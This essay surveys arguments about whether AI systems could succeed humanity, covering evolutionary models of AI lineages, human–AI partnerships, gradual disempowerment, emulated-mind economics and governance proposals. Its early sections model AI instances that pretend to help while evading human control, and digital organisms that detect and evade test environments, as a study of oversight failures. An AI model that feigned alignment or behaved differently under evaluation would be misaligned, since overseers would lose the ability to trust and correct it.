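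Human evolution is much too slow for this to matter soon, since each generation takes 25 to 30 years. The same incentive could affect firms faster, because a company could cut its spending on checks this year and rely on competitors to find the harmful systems.

People could instead punish systems that don't help, for instance by withholding computing power. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an instance's successors by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and multiplying outside human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Genuine help is then the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished instance's successors. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed instances do better by accepting it. Honest instances are sometimes punished by mistake, and a stronger penalty reduces their successors so much that pretending becomes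 more successful. This upper limit exists because pretending always works in the model, and it would be higher if evaluators caught some pretenders.

Pretence can succeed without intelligence. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in Avida from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria put each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that multiplied faster than their parents. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped multiplying there, and resumed when they returned to the main population. When he varied the test conditions at random, mutants evolved that hedged their bets.

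Alignment that people establish through control may also fade slowly after the controls end. Lo and Zhao simulated AI lineages after people had stopped imposing penalties and rewards but still preferentially restored helpful instances. The average aligned share stayed at or above 87% over the first human generation, which they took as fifty AI cycles, but in the long run it was heading for between 20% and 48%, depending on the conditions. Good behaviour in the first years after controls ended would be weak evidence that it would last.

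### When some help is too little

The aligned share that helps an AI lineage grow fastest may be too small for people to survive. In the model:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × [*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm]

Exposure measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises as AI instances become more numerous relative to humans. If it can rise without limit, people avoid eventual decline only if:

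*f* > harm / (benefit + harm)

If aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, more than half of all instances must be aligned for the good to outweigh the harm. With one failure in fifty cycles, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20%, so people would eventually decline if the harm were more than a quarter as large as the benefit. If AI systems could also grow faster than humans without human help, the human population would fall towards zero.

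Butler's conjecture is more plausible if machines cannot restore themselves at all. A shrinking human population would then repair fewer machines, so each failure would do more damage to the AI population, which would put less pressure on people. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such machines could greatly harm people but not drive them to extinction.

In between, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, in which AI systems could restore themselves and a larger human population could give more help. In 52% of the runs, alignment passed the level people needed within ten human generations. One successful run had five failures in the first generation, while an otherwise identical run had one and ended in human decline. Early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to become more useful to it.

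Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, assuming that AI systems could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4% of the combinations, rising to 36.4% when people also gave rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal output. Nobody has good estimates of the values, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. But they suggest that people would do better to reward helpful systems all the time than to rely on rescuing them after failures.

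### What the model assumes

Today's AI systems depend mostly on such rewards, since customers pay for useful work every day. The results on thresholds and human survival, however, mostly assume that people provide only repairs. The model is therefore too pessimistic about the present, as long as customers pay for things that are good for people. When they pay for something that harms others, or that harms them in ways they do not notice, they reward self-directed behaviour.

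A more basic weakness is that the model uses population growth to measure how well people are doing. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as people have become richer, healthier and freer to choose how many children to have, and the model would count this as a loss. The world has more than twenty billion chickens, far more than it would without humans, but chickens have no say in how it is run. People could likewise become more numerous under machines that made every important decision. Machines could therefore succeed humanity even under what Lo and Zhao call coexistence.

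The model also assumes that instances of one lineage choose independently whether to help, although copies of the same AI model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances act together, so a lineage cannot have only some of them help as insurance. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with one failure in twenty cycles and perfect targeting, every instance helps if self-restoration is less than about 16% as good as human restoration, and none helps above that. Coordinated copies could therefore serve people better than independent ones while they depended heavily on people, but stop serving them sooner as that dependence declined.

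Chakraborty (2026) is more optimistic about mutual benefit in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In simulations of humans and AI systems that supply each other's needs, moderate governance produced stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination or lock the partners into an arrangement with little benefit. But Chakraborty's equations assume this exchange of benefits. The simulations show when the exchange could be stable, but they don't test whether competing AI systems would keep up their side of it, which Lo and Zhao examine.

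### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary unit?

Machines could not gain by abandoning people if the two could reproduce only together. The cells of animals and plants, for example, began as a partnership between two microbes that once reproduced separately and now reproduce only together, as a single cell.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey argued in 2023 that people could bring about something similar with a simple rule. Every child would receive a copy of the AI system its parents used, including whatever that system had learned from them. AI systems would then pass from parent to child along with human traits, so natural selection could act on the pair, favouring combinations of person and AI that left more descendants.

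*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes an experiment in which an outside rule made a mixture of two strains of one bacterium a unit of selection. Researchers grew the strains together in sixty small wells. One strain glowed red and the other green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose thirty of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain took over completely within 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest mixtures, both strains survived, though neither had evolved to cooperate with the other.

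The experiment is weak evidence about families because the researchers controlled every transfer, whereas people change their software whenever something better appears. Suppose each new version of a family's AI system keeps 95% of whatever is left of the parents' system's distinctive traits. Lo and Zhao estimate 25 to 120 AI cycles in a human generation, so between 0.2% and 28% of those traits would remain by the time the child had children. Most AI systems would resemble the latest popular model more than anything the grandparents used.

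Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea further in PNAS in 2025. In a passage that Bownds reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI system that spreads throughout human institutions and changes its own code, but does not replicate. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, including AI's influence on whom people marry and what careers they follow, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These signs show that AI can affect human reproduction, but not that humans and AI reproduce together.

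Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, makes this distinction clearer. An autogenic transition would start with something that a lineage produced itself, such as a tool, and end with that product as an inherited part of a new individual. He describes three routes:

- A lasting AI system that does not reproduce could change which people have the most children. Today's large models roughly fit this description, but the combination of humans and AI would have no offspring.
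- AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did.
- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents, as in his 2023 proposal.

For the combination to evolve as a unit, it would have to meet Lewontin's conditions itself:

| Condition | How far human–AI combinations meet it today |
|---|---|
| Variation | Largely met, since people use different systems in different ways |
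| Heredity | Barely met, since some parents pass on devices and accounts but no rule links the generations |
| Differential success | Partly met, since AI can affect who has children, but the combinations do not themselves reproduce |

Rainey thinks companies might also evolve as combined units of people and AI. A firm could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site, and recruit people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent much more closely than most spin-offs do, and competition could favour the firms that copied themselves best. Schönfeldt also proposes that this could happen through organisations, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, but notes that it is still unclear how selection would act jointly on humans and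 replicating AI lineages. Firms look more promising than families because they can copy software exactly and don't have to wait for children to grow up.

In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", while the introduction to the same journal issue, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, treated them as more speculative. His 2026 paper does not predict that one will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). Making no prediction is more defensible, because heredity, the most important condition, is also the furthest from being met.

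### What people would lose

In the transitions that Rainey describes, the parts of the new individual gave up much of their independence. One of the ancient microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of the cell's activity. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that in a human–AI partnership, AI would handle information while people provided reproduction and energy. That would put people in the mitochondrion's position, even though they had created AI.

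The most basic loss would be the freedom to have children without an AI partner. Rainey also fears that states, parties or religious groups would control what the inherited systems taught. Employers might hire and keep the people who complied best with an AI system's routines, and those with other ideas would gradually leave.

People who combined with machines into a single evolutionary individual would not necessarily lose their separate minds. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones, since an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to think as a unit. Someone could therefore be part of such a combination and still object to it.

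Hochberg does not think the prospect of losing autonomy is necessarily threatening, because earlier losses "gave rise to more complex and stable forms of organisation". But that stability would be little comfort to people who had lost control of their own lives. He and Rainey do want people to steer the process to preserve their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

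Joint reproduction would give people a stronger guarantee of survival than the dependence Butler described, because the AI partner could not multiply without them. But it would not guarantee them any say in what the partnership did. Unlike a mitochondrion, an employee of one of Rainey's self-copying firms could resign, but resigning would help little if every other employer worked the same way.

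## Could people lose their place without a takeover?

Like Butler's machines, economies, governments and cultures have needed people, in their case as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why all three serve people at all. If AI systems supply the same things more cheaply, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

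### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or stop buying a product, but also simply because institutions need them. A government that let its workers starve would lose its revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

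They expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human work and judgement. A boycott by people with little money costs a firm little, and people without jobs cannot strike. AI could also be more effective than human staff at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as keeping people on an app for as long as possible.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still grow richer, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even food and shelter. Relative disempowerment would be enough for succession if AI systems ended up making the decisions.

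### From one payroll to the treasury

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each and replaces 800 of them with an AI system that costs $8 million a year. The government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 21%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the AI system | None | $8 million |
| Added profit | None | $40 million |
| Tax on wages | $15 million | $3 million |
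| Tax on added profit | None | $8.4 million |
| Total tax | $15 million | $11.4 million |

Ignoring any tax the AI supplier pays, the government loses about a quarter of this revenue, and only 26% of what remains comes from wages. The insurer's rivals have to copy it or charge more than it does. If competition forces all the insurers to cut premiums, customers gain much of the $40 million, and the government collects less of it.

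If the same thing happens in most industries, the government will come to depend on a few very profitable firms for its tax revenue, and those firms can threaten to move their data centres abroad. Schools and hospitals partly pay for themselves by keeping workers productive, so they will look more like pure costs once the government no longer needs the tax on those workers' wages. The former claims handlers will still be able to vote, but a finance minister choosing between retraining them and providing cheap electricity for data centres will have a new reason to choose the data centres.

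*Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource instead of taxing its people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but wrongly claims that most citizens in all three live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably with support from a state funded by oil, but they cannot vote out their king. Saudi Arabia therefore illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

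Norway is a counterexample. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil. A government's source of income may matter less where citizens already have firm control over the government.

### How losses in one system spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures can each make the others less responsive to people. The table gives some examples.

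| System | What it has needed from people | What AI could supply | Effect on the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and management | Labour and business decisions | Firms that gain wealth can lobby governments and pay for media |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Revenue from AI firms, automated administration and policing | Governments can favour AI firms and suppress protest |
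| Culture | Artists, writers and people to pass ideas on | Articles, films and companionship | Ideas that favour handing decisions to AI can win customers and votes |

Culture is the least obvious case. Human cultures have had to keep enough people alive and productive to spread their ideas. A sect that persuaded all its members to stop farming, for example, would soon have no members left. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without people, an ideology could flourish even while ruining its human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical commentary, accepts that this would remove an important safeguard.

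People's influence in one system can also help them keep it in another. Voters who still have influence can tax AI firms and share out the money, and people with money can pay for the culture they like. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse. That criticism is fair, because even if a loss could spread, people might repair it faster than it spreads.

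### An economy of copied minds

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, reached a similar result from the economics of labour. He imagined that engineers could scan a human brain and run a working copy, which he called an em, on a computer. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. He told Gizmodo what would then determine pay for each type of job:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work

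For example, suppose hardware costs $4,000 a year, and training costs $200,000, spread over a ten-year career. If we ignore the extra payment, a single em would have to earn $24,000 a year to cover its costs. With a thousand copies, training adds only $20 a year to each copy's costs, so the wage falls to $4,020. A person doing the same job could not charge more than that, and few people could live on it.

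Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once a thousand scanned people competed for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

Biological humans would have to retire, but he told MIT IDE that collectively they would be rich and quickly get richer. They would live on what they owned, while ems lived on their wages. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan sums this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who expected people to keep getting richer.

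### What the argument assumes about copying

According to a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, wages fall this far only if enough ems agree to make copies and do not organise to avoid competing with each other. Governments could also limit copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and surveillance. A minimum wage in one country would raise pay there, though employers could move the work elsewhere.

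Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, who would work hard and serve without complaint. Employers would be selecting people for these traits, as breeders do with dogs. This makes a revolt by the copies less likely, but it would not restore human wages.

Hanson expected brain copies to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human abilities. He was wrong, since language models are in wide use and nobody has copied a human brain. But his argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy. One of its assumptions is easier to meet for AI models, because developers do not need a model's agreement to copy it.

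The supply of computer chips matters more. While chips are scarce, firms bid up the price of running a copy, which keeps human labour worth paying for in some jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that new technology could keep wages up for a time by making labour more productive. It argues that progress will eventually slow, leaving land and energy as the main limits, and that it is highly plausible human wages would then fall below what people need to live.

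### What it assumes about property

People can live on investments only if the law keeps protecting their ownership. Ems would have some reason to support such laws, because they too would eventually retire and depend on savings. But in Hanson's scenario a typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, and the em era might last only a year or two. To the ems that would be one or two thousand years, and human property would have to survive any political upheavals during that time.

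Humans could also be wealthy as a group while some individuals are poor. Someone who rents a flat and has no savings would have neither wages nor investments, and would depend on relatives, charity or the state. Caplan complains that the book neglects the welfare of biological humans, which is what most of its readers care about.

### Can ownership outlast usefulness?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that losing wages would not by itself take economic power away from humanity. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may drive them down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax anything above that. Competition also doesn't obviously require AI systems to own anything, since a person can let an AI system run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

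On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. The author guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. These are rough personal estimates, but it is right to distinguish the disempowerment of everyone from concentration of power, because if fifty people ruled, machines would not have succeeded humanity, however terrible that rule was for everyone else.

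The weakness of this objection is that people would depend on ownership far more than they do now. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but a retired person who loses a pension may have nothing. If nearly everyone lived on investments or state payments, a single change in the law could ruin them. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, and an AI system that managed their money could make every important choice while they kept receiving dividends. If the law let AI systems keep their earnings, their ability to reinvest almost everything would also put human owners at a disadvantage.

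### Can votes?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this. In rich democracies, most do no paid work and none serve as soldiers, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to grow old themselves and may have parents to support. The owners of AI firms have less reason to side with unemployed claims handlers, because they do not expect to become unemployed claims handlers themselves. Legal powers can also become ceremonial. British monarchs still formally appoint the prime minister, but they long ago lost the freedom to choose whomever they like. It took a civil war and the overthrow of another king to bring that about, so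 it is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed.

People may also resist before their votes lose influence. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Neither movement had much lasting direct effect. He thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better because many are highly skilled, and notes that American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge, and suggests the European Union may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

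Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with automated security forces could contain a revolt without soldiers' consent. Protest is therefore strongest while firms still need workers and governments still need people to police the streets.

### Assistants that defend their users

An AI assistant loyal to its user could warn them when a policy or contract would reduce their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would certainly want truthful advice of this kind, and that there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Unlike a sudden seizure of power, a slow decline would also leave people time to notice and respond.

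Loyal assistants would help, but companies and governments would have them too. If a tenant with a cheap assistant sues a property company that can spend a thousand times as much on computing, the tenant will probably do worse than if both sides used human lawyers, because the lawyers would be closer in ability. Thousands of tenants would also have to agree on a goal, which the company's systems would already share.

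An assistant can also follow a user's wishes without protecting their long-term interests. People may choose assistants that flatter them or play down distant dangers, and a developer whose assistant tells them unwelcome truths could lose customers to one whose assistant does not. The critic concedes this possibility in a sympathetic reconstruction of the argument, in which the people who want honest AI become a shrinking minority.

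### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

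Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that safety-critical fields adopt AI well after it becomes available. Similarly, factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged whole buildings around electric motors.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If management and politics resemble that kind of research, people will keep important roles in them for longer than results in mathematics suggest.

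This is a strong objection to forecasts of rapid displacement, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Slow institutions may also be slow to protect people. A legislature that takes ten years to revise its tax system could still be taxing wages heavily long after most wages have disappeared. An industry can also change even if its old firms do not adapt, as in Alchian's example of rising wages. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want serious reforms to institutions rather than relying on their slowness.

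### What the American figures show

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, while profits made up a record share (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, International Business Times, 2026). The Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

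Labor's share in nonfarm businesses, a different official measure, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Because the two figures come from different measures, the gap between them does not mean that workers lost three points in three months.

Most of the decline came before language models. The nonfarm measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation, weaker unions and automation among the causes, and automation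 includes much more than AI.

Labour's share can also fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose workers and owners each receive $50 of every $100 of income. If pay then rises by 4% and profits by 10%, workers receive $52 out of $107, or 48.6%, even though they earn more than before. AI could contribute to this, for example by raising chip makers' profits. Gross domestic income also includes the wear and ageing of equipment, so heavy spending on chips that soon become obsolete can reduce labour's share.

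The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Replacing staff with AI should raise output per hour, but so should better machinery or the closure of inefficient firms, so the increase does not show that AI is displacing workers. Modest growth does not rule out displacement either, because people who lose their jobs to AI may move into less productive work and pull down the average.

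Labour's share of income could become misleading. Hanson expects it to rise in his scenario because ems count as workers, even though biological humans no longer earn wages. National accounts today treat a software system's earnings as its owner's income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

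Researchers could detect displacement from work by comparing similar firms before and after some of them adopt AI, and by following the hours, pay and later jobs of the people affected. They would need different data to detect loss of influence, such as how many hiring and spending decisions take effect without a person's approval, how much public revenue comes from human wages, and how often governments follow voters when AI firms want something else.

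## Can people still decide the outcome?

Slow institutions may give people extra years, but this helps only if somebody can use those years to change course. Richard Sutton, the AI researcher who compares AIs to children, doubts that anybody can. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons for considering succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
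2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

He concluded that the future belongs either to AI or to "augmented humans", people whose abilities AI has enhanced. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that unenhanced humans will lose their place, because enhancing people does not by itself mean that machines succeed them.

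### Testing Sutton's argument

Humanity has no single authority, but stopping one technology takes far less agreement than running the world. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries restricted without a world government.

Researchers may be able to build intelligence without understanding it, since developers understand little of how their own language models work. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks such models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, so in his view the field still needs major discoveries. He told Patel that the universe is moving from replication, in which living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, to design, in which makers understand what they make. He hopes for that future, but today's models are still closer to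 replication because their developers understand so little about them.

Forecasts from late 2026 mostly support the claim that AI will pass the human level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his co-founder's estimate. Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

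These forecasts are weaker evidence that nobody can prevent AI from passing the human level. A prediction that this will happen by 2030 is partly a prediction that governments will allow it, so using it as proof that they have no choice would be circular.

The claim that intelligence brings power is the weakest of the four. It helps explain why humans dominate other animals, but it poorly explains which humans hold power over others. Politicians, not the physicists who built the atomic bomb, decided whether to drop it. Power also comes from law, property, weapons and allies, and a brilliant system that works for somebody else may increase that person's power instead of its own. A large enough gap in ability might eventually outweigh these other sources of power, but only if people built systems that act for themselves, whether knowingly or not.

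Sutton also said that change should be voluntary. That is a good principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that change is inevitable, because change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but never keep from the valley floor. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

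Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found street grids, tax officials and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years.

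This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If one AI laboratory closed, another would probably build something similar. But nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult, so we can learn little from their case about what would happen if governments stopped every laboratory at once.

Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to stop a technology succeed only where a good substitute exists. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so states built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed, as did American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like an exception, but one generation of restraint is weak evidence because cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage.

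People did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but they have greatly limited their spread and use. Eighty years after the first one was built, only nine states have them, although many more could build them, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

The essay also accepts that people can delay a technology, and a delay can change the outcome if it gives them time to put safeguards in place. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Ege Erdil, one of the essay's three authors, expects full automation later than many do. His median estimate was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026. Fourteen years is long enough to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Full automation also would not by itself mean that machines had succeeded humanity.

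### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave people a reason to want control over evolution. He argued that it could keep producing more complex and intelligent systems while eliminating everything people care about. If minds can be copied and altered, those that only work could outcompete those that spend time and resources on play, art and friendship. In a more extreme version, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules, until a sophisticated economy runs with nobody conscious in it.

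Assadi calls such an outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition leads the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, with farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, farming spread to almost everyone without anybody choosing it for humanity.

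Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, a single top-level decision-making order that can prevent competition from deciding the outcome. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it could tax or forbid practices that would otherwise win. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. According to Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism*, he thinks a singleton will more likely than not arise eventually.

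The dangers of a singleton are serious. People living under a tyranny today can sometimes flee, and other countries show them that life could be different. Under a bad singleton, they would have nowhere to go. Even a well-meaning singleton could make a mistake that lasted for centuries, because no rival would do better and expose it. An attempt to create one could also start a war, since other powers would have reason to attack while they still could. And if the singleton were an AI system that people could not overrule, the competition would end, but machines would have succeeded humanity.

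Assadi describes two other ways to escape competition. Rivals might coordinate without a ruler, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, and they watched each other for cheating. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

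If competition decides the outcome whenever all three protections are missing, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

Each probability assumes that the protections before it have failed. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first. Someone who sets each of the three probabilities at 70% must accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. They could bring this minimum below 5% with three equal probabilities only by giving each protection about a 63% chance of appearing when those before it have failed, and few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

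### Is planning by rivals enough?

Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows. In many countries, fewer infants die and families have fewer children, which removes much of what natural selection works on. People also breed or genetically modify their livestock and crops. By their figures, 96% of mammals by weight now evolve partly under human control. They see the same trend in culture, where people now codify laws and languages that once developed without a plan. They argue that AI systems that surpassed us would have no reason to put up with "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" and would design their own improvements.

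This may well be right about the mechanism, but it gives little reason to think machines won't succeed humanity. If AI systems planned their own evolution, they would escape blind selection, but people would still have lost control.

Separate plans can also add up to a result that nobody planned, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge for markets. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to spend six months on safety tests before a release. The table shows one laboratory's gains, in arbitrary units.

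| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 10 | 4 |
| It skips the tests | 12 | 6 |

Each laboratory gains 2 more by skipping, whatever its rival does. If both skip, each ends up with 6 instead of 10. A fine of more than 2 for skipping would solve this, though it would have to exceed 4 if inspectors caught only half of all violations. Better foresight would not help, because both laboratories already fully understand their position.

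Rivals who face the same decision year after year can sometimes keep testing without the threat of fines, because each expects the other to stop if it stops. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and this fails if either believes that one release could win the race permanently. Recursive self-improvement makes that belief more plausible.

### Refusing to build it

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people should stop before that point. "Humanity can, very concretely, decide not to build our replacement," he writes. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks that only systems with all three could replace people wholesale. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which could be extremely capable but would lack at least one of the three.

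Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would report how much computing power they use to train and run AI. Governments would set hard caps on both, enforced partly by controls built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had not been careless. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed or released them. He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

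A fixed cap on computing power would weaken as methods improved. If developers halved the computing power needed for the same results each year, after five years the cap would allow a model that would originally have needed 32 times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap despite growing commercial pressure.

Barnett and colleagues raise a more basic problem with tools. A better vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner work faster, but every room still needs a cleaner, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without people. Buyers would therefore prefer the robots. If restrictions last only where substitutes are good, Aguirre's plan depends on how closely tools can match autonomous systems, which will vary by use. A drug company might lose little by using tools, because clinical trials take years anyway. Armies would find it hardest to keep refusing autonomous systems,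 because waiting for human approval could lose them battles.

Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more independent AI systems later. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. He thinks political will is what is missing now.

### Which part of selection to change

Less drastic proposals would let AI systems keep developing but interfere with selection. Hendrycks suggests designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Müller and colleagues want to control copying, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and prevent AI systems from benefiting from deception. The Brighter Side of News lists their more specific measures, including human approval before a system deploys itself and reviews of adapters (small sets of added weights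 that change a model's behaviour) and merges (combinations of several models).

Rana and Singh turn some of these ideas into rules that an auditor could check. An AI agent would not be allowed to obtain cloud computing by itself or be deployed without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and adapters pass from one version to the next.

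| Part of selection | Proposals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Human approval for self-deployment (Müller and colleagues); no independent purchase of cloud computing (Rana and Singh) | Firms still make as many copies as they want |
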